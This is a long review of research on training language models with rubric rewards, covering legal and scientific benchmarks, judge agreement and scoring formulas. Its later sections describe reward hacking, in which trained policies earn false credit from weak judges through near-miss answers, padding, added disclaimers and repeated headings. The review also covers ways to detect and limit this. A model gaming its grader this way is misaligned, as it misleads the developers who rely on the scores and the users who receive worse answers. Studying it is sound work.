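In one case, the beneficiary of an accident policy sued the insurer for payment after the insured person died, and the court dismissed the claim. The root of the tree holds the claim (the insurer should pay) and the court's order. Below it is the question of whether the contract covers the death. The contract covers it only if the cause was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, so each of those three conditions becomes a separate issue. Choking would count as external, but a pre-existing medical condition would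 not. The issues further down are factual. The deceased had fainted after drinking on several earlier occasions, which pointed to a pre-existing condition.

Each issue in the tree records what a party argued and whether the court accepted it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracts the tree from the judgment, then makes a second pass to correct mistakes. It is supposed to add nothing of its own, unlike the generator that wrote the boric acid rubric. Lee and colleagues checked 50 training cases by hand and found faults in about 6% of the 306 issues, mostly arguments with no basis in the stated facts. Only one of the 50 cases was unanswerable. They corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the 24,106 training cases as the model wrote them.

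The same model also writes the statement of facts from the whole judgment, because the section headed "Facts" often leaves out circumstantial details. This makes the task easier than a lawyer's, because the policy receives the facts as the court found them, after the trial has separated the relevant ones from the rest.

The score has a maximum of 10 points. For a case with N issues below the root, it is

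$$S = 5\,o + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{3}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j d_j$$

Here o is 1 if the response predicts the court's order exactly, m is 1 if the response raises issue j, and d is 1 if it also reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. Predicting the order is worth 5 points, raising the issues is worth 2, and matching the court's conclusions on them is worth 3. Lee and colleagues chose this split because they consider predicting the order the main purpose of the task.

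### How closely lawyers and models agree on the marks

Seven licensed Korean lawyers, in two groups that couldn't confer, marked responses to 44 of the test cases. Ten language models marked responses with the same trees. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on the total score with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same response, and D_e is the expected value of that difference if the scores were paired at random. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two groups of lawyers reached 0.87. The proprietary models from OpenAI and Google reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers. Among Google's small open models, Gemma-3-12B reached 0.53 and Gemma-3-4B only 0.20.

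These figures mostly reflect agreement about the final order. If two raters disagree about the order, their totals differ by 5 points, which adds 25 to the squared differences. If they disagree about whether a response correctly decided one of six issues, their totals differ by half a point, which adds 0.25. A disagreement about the order counts a hundred times as much, and the order is the easiest thing to check. The 0.87 can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.59 between the experts in *PRBench*, because that kappa comes from single criteria.

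When the models erred, they were usually too lenient. They accepted legal concepts that resembled the one in the tree but had a different legal meaning, while the lawyers did not.

Lee and colleagues also had the models give each response one overall score from 0 to 10 with the complete judgment in view. A short guide fixed some of the scores. For example, a response that handled about half the issues correctly earned 3 if it got the order wrong and 7 if it got the order right. The models agreed with one another less on these scores than when they marked issue by issue, which supports the idea that a checklist makes marks more consistent than a comparison with the whole expert answer. This doesn't show that the checklist marks are more accurate, because the models were compared with one another and not with lawyers. Some of the consistency also comes from the checklist's fixed formula, since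 two models that agree about the order already agree about half the score. Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy on the overall score, so LEGIT doesn't show which scoring method gives the better reward.

### What training on the tree changed

The training experiment used Gemma-3-4B as the policy. Gemma-3-27B graded the responses during training and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded them at test time, so the policy couldn't raise its test score by learning the test judge's biases.

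| Model | LEGIT score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 4.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded for the final order only | 4.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded with the full score | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, untrained | 4.82 |

The full reward brought the small model nearly level with one almost seven times its size. Lee and colleagues report that the policy trained on the full score predicted the final order correctly more often than the policy trained only on that prediction. Its lead on the full score is less surprising, since it was trained on that score. If single-case scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points (a guess), the lead of 0.46 over 300 cases is roughly two standard errors. Each method had only one training run.

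Rewarding the issues could plausibly improve the orders, because it can separate responses that all get the order wrong. Under GRPO, a group of eight such responses provides no training signal if only the order counts. For a case that the policy decides correctly one time in twenty, about two groups in three will be entirely wrong (0.95⁸ = 0.66). In another LEGIT case, a company in debt had settled with one creditor at the expense of the rest, and two models both predicted the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identified all three legal conditions for revoking the settlement, while the Korean model EXAONE-3.5-32B had identified one. A reward for the order alone gives both responses zero, but the tree ranks Gemini's higher.

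Training also made the policy raise fewer of the issues. The formula never deducts points for raising an issue, so the cause must be indirect. In a case with six issues, raising one more earns a third of a point even if the conclusion on it is wrong. That gain disappears if the extra issue lowers the chance of a correct order by 7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that a wrong conclusion on a sub-issue damages the conclusion above it more than leaving the sub-issue out does. They think the policy learned to avoid subtle issues it would probably get wrong.

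This is a good trade-off for someone who wants a forecast of the outcome. A lawyer preparing a case might prefer the untrained model, because they can correct a wrong conclusion but may not notice a missing issue. Letting the policy read relevant statutes and precedents didn't have this drawback. It raised the score by about 0.4 points and improved all three of its parts.

### Legal criteria that don't come from the case

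Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, start from a definition of good legal writing instead of a particular judgment. Legal experts listed what a sound answer under Chinese law requires, compared answers from several models with reference answers to find common faults, and arranged the results under three headings:

- Style covers precise terminology, objective language and sentence structure. A program measures how closely a response resembles 1,000 real Chinese judgments.
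- Element covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. A judge model scores each from 0 to 1.
- Chain covers whether the reasoning steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. A program checks this where the task prescribes the steps, and a judge model does so elsewhere.

This rubric is generic, and the judge model has no reference answer. The rubric's instructions for statutes give a very low score to "according to relevant law" and a high score to a named law with an article number. For the question about the tenant and the broken heating, the judge can check whether a response cites a specific article, but has to determine on its own whether that article applies.

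Cai and colleagues use a preference reward model instead of using the rubric scores directly in GRPO, because the rubric often gave different answers the same score. They have five models answer each question, rank the answers with the rubric, and train the reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, to predict the ranking from pairs.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with a separate policy trained for each heading. In the imitation stage, each policy learned from the answers the rubric scored highest. The simple reward compares a response with a known result, such as the charge the model has to predict. For style, it measures word overlap with a reference text.

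| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Imitation, then simple reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Imitation, then learned reward | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The learned reward clearly beat the simple one only on Element. This is stronger evidence than a gain on HealthBench would be, because Element checks answers to tasks such as predicting the length of a criminal sentence, rather than grading with a rubric. Cai and colleagues attribute the gain to supervising several aspects of an answer. But the learned reward also carries knowledge from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that scored the training answers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

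A Skywork model, a general-purpose preference reward model with no special legal training, was better than the rubric at picking good answers. When each method had to choose one of five answers on the Element test, Skywork's choices scored 68.0, those of the reward model trained on the rubric scored 66.3, and the rubric's own scored 60.3. Random choices would have scored about 49.6. Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy with Skywork, so the comparison covers only choosing between answers.

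### When courts and lawyers disagree

A rubric made from one judgment treats that court's view as the correct answer. Lee and colleagues tried to keep only cases where the law determines the outcome, a filter that removes much of what lawyers argue about in practice. They excluded criminal cases, because a Korean court may choose a sentence within a range, such as six months to two years. They also excluded any judgment with terms like "compensation for damages" or "negligence rate", which suggest that the court had to use discretion.

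Filtering judgments by keyword doesn't remove every case on which courts could reasonably disagree. In one insurance case, OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the person had choked. LEGIT counts this as an error because the court found otherwise, but two careful courts could differ on how to weigh the report against a history of fainting. A keyword filter also keeps judgments that a higher court later reversed.

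The lawyers' high agreement doesn't resolve this objection, because they were asked to mark whether a response matched the court's decision, not whether the court was right.

The scoring formula gives a low score to a well-argued dissent. Suppose a response to a case with six issues raises all of them, agrees with the court on four, differs on two and so reaches the opposite order. It earns 2 points for coverage and 2 for correct conclusions, a total of 4. A response that gives the right order without reasons earns 5. No response with the wrong order can score more than 5, however good its reasoning.

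Training on many judgments doesn't solve the problem, because the reward favours the more common view. Suppose 70% of courts let a tenant withhold rent when the heating is broken and 30% don't, in cases that look alike on paper. A policy that always sides with the tenant earns the 5 points for the order in 70% of cases, or 3.5 points on average. A policy that sides with the tenant 70% of the time earns them in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, or 2.9 points on average. The policy therefore learns to side with the tenant every time. That is the best forecast, but a client deciding whether to stop paying rent also needs to know that 30% of courts rule the other way, and the score gives no points for saying so.

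In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) train an agent that searches statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines before it predicts the law, charge and prison term in a Chinese criminal case. Their rubrics grade the agent's search queries. In one example, the accused borrowed someone's phone and ran off with it. A search for "elements of the crime of fraud" is poor. A better query would cover whether the victim meant to give up the phone, because that distinguishes fraud from theft.

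To find such criteria, a strong model compares two attempts at the same case, one of which came closer to the court's result. The method keeps a criterion only if it also favours the better attempt in other pairs. This works well when one attempt named the wrong crime. But an attempt counts as fully successful only if it predicts the exact prison term. If the court imposed 14 months and one attempt predicted 14 and another 15, the model has to explain what the second did wrong, even though it may have done nothing wrong. Checking against other pairs should remove criteria that reflect chance, but not those that reflect sentencing habits that other courts don't share.

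LEGIT's formula suggests a partial remedy. Its coverage points are fairly safe from disagreement, unlike its points for the order and the conclusions, because a response can raise an issue and present both sides' arguments whichever way the court ruled. A developer could keep the coverage points in every case and award the rest only where several judgments agree. On contested issues, a criterion could require the response to say that courts have ruled both ways. None of these studies trained a policy on such a rubric. The instructions for labelling PLawBench's criteria, which Lv and colleagues used for their dependency method, normally treat the conclusion as a core part of the answer.

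*LexReward* avoids depending on one court by withholding the court's decision from its judge model. It relies instead on that model's interpretation of the law, which has less authority than a court's judgment and is harder to inspect.

### From a paper to a goal and ten criteria

A research paper describes a problem and one way of solving it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses papers to teach a model to write research plans. It draws on machine-learning papers from two leading conferences, medical papers, and preprints from eight quantitative fields. The work was done mostly at Meta.

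1. Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, reads a paper and describes up to three new insights in it.
2. For each insight, it writes a research goal that sets out the problem as the researchers first faced it, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts the 15 criteria to 10, scores the results and keeps the best set from each paper.

One goal is to build a system that improves the documentation of software tools, based on how well language models use the tools. About half the criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as that the system must run without human help. The others come from the paper's own solution. One is that the system should proceed by trial and error, as people do when they learn a tool. Another is that it should stop editing once successive versions of the documentation show that no more changes are needed.

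The second kind of criterion makes the rubric useful but also unfair to some good plans. A plan to learn from records of past tool use, without running new trials, might meet the goal and still fail the criterion on trial and error. Goel and colleagues told Llama to list only features that any valid plan must have. Experts later rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary, so about one in six may penalise a reasonable alternative.

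During training, a frozen copy of the initial policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grades the plans. The copy can judge better than it can plan because it is given the criteria and the reference solution, which the policy is not. For each criterion, it lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines require, for instance, that the plan be specific, justified and no more costly than necessary. A criterion counts as met only if the list is empty, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Because plans grew much longer in early runs, a plan of more than 750 words loses a full point, equal to the maximum reward.

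Smaller experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy tested the parts of this design. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the results.

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reward from the general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Reward from the paper's criteria only | 19.8% |
| Reward from both | 29.7% |

Imitation did badly here, as it did with medical answers. The policy trained this way copied the style of the reference solutions and began to ignore explicit requirements. The policy in the last row has an advantage because the test used both the criteria and the guidelines. But when three frontier models from 2025 were asked only which plan was better, they also chose its plans over those from the policy trained on the guidelines (63% of comparisons) and the policy trained on the criteria (69%).

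Another of these runs addresses a combination that Gunjal and colleagues never tested, a judge with both a rubric and a reference solution. With a small judge, removing the reference solution lowered the score from 21.7% to 20.0%. The reference therefore added little to the rubric, although Llama's reference solutions were vague and met only 24.1% of the criteria.

### What the experts preferred

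Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained versions of the 30-billion-parameter model. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of cases (± 5.3 points). On a scale of 1 to 10, the average rating was 7.89 for the trained model's plans, up from 7.31 for the untrained model's.

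| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The expert comparison is better evidence than a benchmark graded with checklists, because the experts compared the plans before they saw any criteria. The trained model's plans were more thorough but more complicated, and experts found the untrained model's plans easier to follow. Training against a checklist of required features would produce that pattern. One of the seven guidelines does cover needless complexity, but Qwen judged it poorly. During training, Qwen's scores for cost and effort rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell.

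All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals, and for 31 of those they preferred the trained model's plan. If each expert had independently picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). So they agreed no more often than three people who shared a general preference for the trained model but had no common view of the individual plans. The overall preference is clear, but one expert's verdict on one plan is very weak evidence of which plan is better, and a rubric from a single paper may not be much better evidence.

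### Other fields and stronger judges

Outside machine learning, only language models judged the plans. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored plans against the criteria and, separately, chose the better of two plans without using the criteria. The rubric scores below are averages over the three models, calculated from the published figures. The policy in each row was trained on papers from that row's field.

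| Field | Rubric score, untrained | Rubric score, trained | GPT-5 prefers trained plan | Gemini prefers trained plan | Claude prefers trained plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Preprints, eight fields | 27.3% | 30.6% | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Rubric scores rose in every field with each of the three judges, which were all stronger than the Qwen model that had graded the training plans. The gains were smallest for the preprints. Mathematics remained the hardest subject in that set, though its score rose from 14.3% to 17.9%.

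Training on one field also helped in others. The policy trained on medical papers scored 29.8% on machine learning and 32.1% on the preprints, where it beat the policy trained on preprints, though it had also trained for longer (140 steps against 100). Medical papers contain little about physics or economics, so the policy must have learned general habits of planning, such as giving specifics and justifying choices. Goel and colleagues think these habits make a research plan good, but the habits may equally be what makes a language model score a plan highly.

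Claude gave the trained model's medical plans higher rubric scores than the untrained model's, 43.5% against 38.8%. But when it compared the plans directly, it preferred the trained model's only 28.5% of the time. Either the rubric rewarded things that didn't make the plans better overall, or Claude's direct choices were poor.

There is some reason to distrust Claude's preferences, which matched the expert majority only half the time on machine-learning goals (kappa 0.08). GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with the experts more often (kappa 0.44 and 0.27), and both preferred the trained plans in all three fields. Claude's rubric scores aren't independent evidence either, because Claude had helped select the criteria and Goel and colleagues used its scores to decide when to stop training. They stopped the machine-learning run at step 100. From about step 120, Qwen's scores kept rising but Claude's didn't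 keep pace, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail.

No medical researchers took part in the study, so none judged whether the trained medical plans are better. Nobody carried out a plan in any field either, so the experts' view that the trained plans would lead to better results is still a prediction.

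## Does a rising rubric score mean better answers?

Training with a rubric reward almost always raises the rubric score, because each update favours whatever the judge marks highly. The answers may still fail to improve, because the judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet. On the bicarbonate question, for example, it might give the overdose response credit for noting an adjusted dose. The judge may also mark every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. No criterion for the bicarbonate question mentions blood tests, so a response that recommends the right dose and then advises against further tests would lose no points for that advice.

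*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately in medicine and science. The researchers work at Scale AI, and three of them also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub and were written by models, not derived directly from experts' answers. In each subject, the researchers trained the model once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The panel played no part in training, so the trained model could not adapt to it.

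The researchers chose the two judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's responses. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all criteria that the candidate accepted but the panel rejected.

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
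| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used in their main experiment. Goel and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B to grade research plans, though they gave it stricter instructions and a reference solution.

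An agreement of 83% can still leave many of the judge's credits wrong. The panel gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the medical points. If the judge wrongly credits another 10% of all criteria, roughly a third of the credits it gives are wrong before training begins.

### Credits that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and asked how many of those credits were undeserved. They call the answer the exploitation rate:

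$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test questions, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge accepts the criterion now but rejected it at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Suppose the judge newly accepts three criteria on the bicarbonate question: the safe dose (5 points), the reason for a partial correction (4) and the patient's data (3). If the whole panel rejects only the criterion about the reason, because the response urged caution without giving one, the rate is 4/12, or 33%. The measure tends to be too low because it doesn't count a credit as wrong if even one panel member accepts the criterion.

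With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These larger policies earned more from the panel than the small policy did, but a similar share of their new credits was false.

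Once a policy has learned the criteria it can learn, most of the new credits will be the judge's mistakes, even if the policy stops changing. A rising rate of mistaken credits therefore doesn't by itself prove that the policy is getting better at fooling the judge. The rewards are better evidence. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

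HealthBench gave the same picture with different questions, physicians' criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. These are the scores of the two medical runs on 1,000 of its conversations:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of what it had gained. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%.) A drop of 1.5 points in a single run is weak evidence. The final gap of nearly 4 points between the policies trained with the two judges is stronger evidence, although it also rests on one run per judge. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished well above its starting point, so on this test the judge's errors wasted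 only part of the improvement.

### Near misses

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence what had gone wrong in each case, without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them.
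- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had at most implied it, or accepted a claim that lacked the required reason or qualification.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one, or merely checked that the response was on the right topic.

A grader could easily make the first mistake when applying the two-part calculation criterion in the bicarbonate rubric. The second mistake would be to credit "go slowly" as an explanation of why overcorrection is dangerous.

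The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy wrote more and more responses that came close to a criterion without meeting it, and apparently didn't find new ways to exploit the judge. Limiting each criterion to one requirement may therefore prevent some of these errors, because the judge could no longer accept a response that meets only half of a criterion.

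Some of these "errors" are differences in strictness, and the panel's strictness may not match an expert's. On a separate set of verdicts by medical and science experts, the panel members reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.75 to 0.76 for GPT-4o-mini. The panel was thus no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge. The two training judges also scored close to each other on this set, but judges that look similar on a fixed set of responses can have quite different effects once a policy trains against them.

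One way around the problem of an imperfect panel is to build known biases into a judge. Researchers did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so they didn't need a second judge to tell when the policy had begun to exploit those biases.

### Correct marks for a worse answer

A better judge can't make up for something important that the rubric omits. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to 500 questions from the untrained policy and the final policy of the strong-judge medical run. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when it didn't.

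The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judge models agreed on the direction of the overall change, but their instructions favored short answers. The judges had to rank a short, fully accurate response above a long list with several mistakes. They also had to score correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. The trained policy's responses were nearly three times as long, so they could lose points for correctness without containing a higher proportion of errors.

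That seems to be roughly what happened. As responses to the same question met more of the criteria that ask for content, the number of incorrect claims rose (a correlation of 0.20), while the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). *From Refuse to Richness* is consistent with this, since its rubric reward more than doubled the number of claims per response. A specialist might tolerate a few more mistakes in a longer answer, but a patient who can't tell which claims are wrong is worse off.

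No people took part in this comparison, and the result might have been less lopsided if the instructions had not mentioned length. The experts in the study by Goel and colleagues did prefer a rubric-trained model's plans, perhaps because its training penalised long plans.

The effect also depends on the questions. On HealthBench conversations, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 57% of non-tied cases, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but that can't explain these ratings, because the judges never saw the criteria and the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics as before. A more likely reason is that the responses on HealthBench grew by a factor of only 1.7.

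Judge error and omission aren't fully separate in practice. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the model it started from when the judge had no rubric.

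### Rubrics that ask for more

A model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions by what they check. Criteria that reward a response for including something, usually a fact but sometimes a disclaimer or formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether the content is true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%.

During training, the policy's share of the points for inclusion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the points for correctness and restraint fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any answer without medical knowledge.

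The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not all the ways an answer can be wrong, bloated or beside the point. It is less certain that the imbalance causes the decline. Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), and the other criteria showed no such link. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with the weight shifted towards correctness, which would be needed to test the cause.

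RubricHub may be an extreme case. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces RubricHub's 16 criteria for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One criterion rewards a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", another the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a third a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Another rewards a brief, direct statement. Training on such rubrics encourages a policy to pad its answers.

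Rubrics derived from an expert's answer should contain fewer demands of this kind, but they can still contain some. Every criterion for the bicarbonate question requires the answer to include something, and even the pitfall penalises omitting a warning.

### Better judges and earlier stopping

The most direct remedy for judge error is a better judge, and the comparison above is good evidence that it works, but GPT-OSS-120B is considerably more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini. The 20-billion-parameter version agreed with the panel nearly as often, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with it.

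A developer who has to use a weak judge can stop training before the damage is done. The difficulty is knowing when, because the weak judge's own reward keeps rising. For this, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. The policy first writes responses with the rubric in its instructions. The trainer then measures how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and without it:

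$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(o_i \mid x) - \ell(o_i \mid x, C)\Big]$$

Here o is a response written with the rubric C in view, x is the question, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops moving or widens again, the policy has stopped learning those criteria, even if the judge's reward is still rising.

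Within each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The responses written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout the weak-judge runs, so the gap didn't narrow merely because those responses got worse.

Stopping on time gave a modest gain. Across the three policy sizes, a developer who used the gap to decide when to stop would have ended at most 0.13 points of panel reward below the best possible stopping point, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for one who relied on the weak judge.

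The gap also can't detect omissions in the rubric, because it measures how close the policy has come to that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have kept training, but the judges without a rubric preferred the policy from before training.

### Adding criteria during training

A developer can add a missing criterion to a rubric once the policy's responses reveal the gap. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that automates this. At each training step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to a question, with one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. This adds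 about eight criteria to the rubric before the judge scores the responses.

In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, but one adds an unnecessary remark about solubility, while the other usefully notes that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two responses shows both differences, which the rubric score does not reflect.

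Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the error in the training update. If the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, this error is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound, provided that the criterion matters.

The original rubrics in this study came from people, including specialists in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

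| Reward in training | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| + fixed general criteria | 39.7 | 36.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| + criteria from single responses | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| + comparison with the initial policy | 41.4 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
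| + comparison with the previous policy | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The improvement on expert questions was small. The last version gained 2.3 points on held-out human-written rubrics, and the policy could get most of that gain from criteria based on single responses. On GPQA-Diamond, it answered about four more of the 198 questions correctly. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 46.4 to 55.0, but the gain was only 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so the added criteria did not stop the policy from winning comparisons by writing more.

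Rezaei and colleagues didn't track the policy with a stronger judge during training, so their results don't show whether new criteria prevent or delay a decline. The instructions also forbid o3-mini to add criteria from its own knowledge, so it can only write criteria about points on which the two responses differ. If both recommend giving 780 mEq at once, comparing them won't produce a criterion against it.

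### Leaving out criteria at random

At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They score all responses in a GRPO group with the same reduced rubric so that the rewards stay comparable. This is meant to prevent a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from raising the reward at every step.

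A little arithmetic shows which responses this affects. Let u be a response's lead over the group average in rubric points, and let δ be the difference between its own mark on a criterion and the group's average mark. If each criterion drops out with probability f, then

$$\text{mean of } u = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance of } u = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one through a single 4-point criterion and the other through four 1-point criteria, with δ equal to 1 for both. At f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points. The first is either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for responses that depend on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism, partly because GRPO later divides by the standard deviation,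 which complicates it.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more expensive model, graded each policy's responses to other questions. The medical questions came from a hard subset of HealthBench, and the science questions came from ResearchQA. In the table, "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

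| Policy | Subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

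The decline without dropout is the clearest case of over-optimisation in this literature. In science, the largest policy peaked near step 200 and had lost more than 21 points by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's scores stayed high. By then, all of the policy's responses reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, the policy without dropout did better at its peak than either dropout policy did late in training. A developer who can tell when to stop training gains more from stopping than from dropout, which is mainly useful in case training runs too long.

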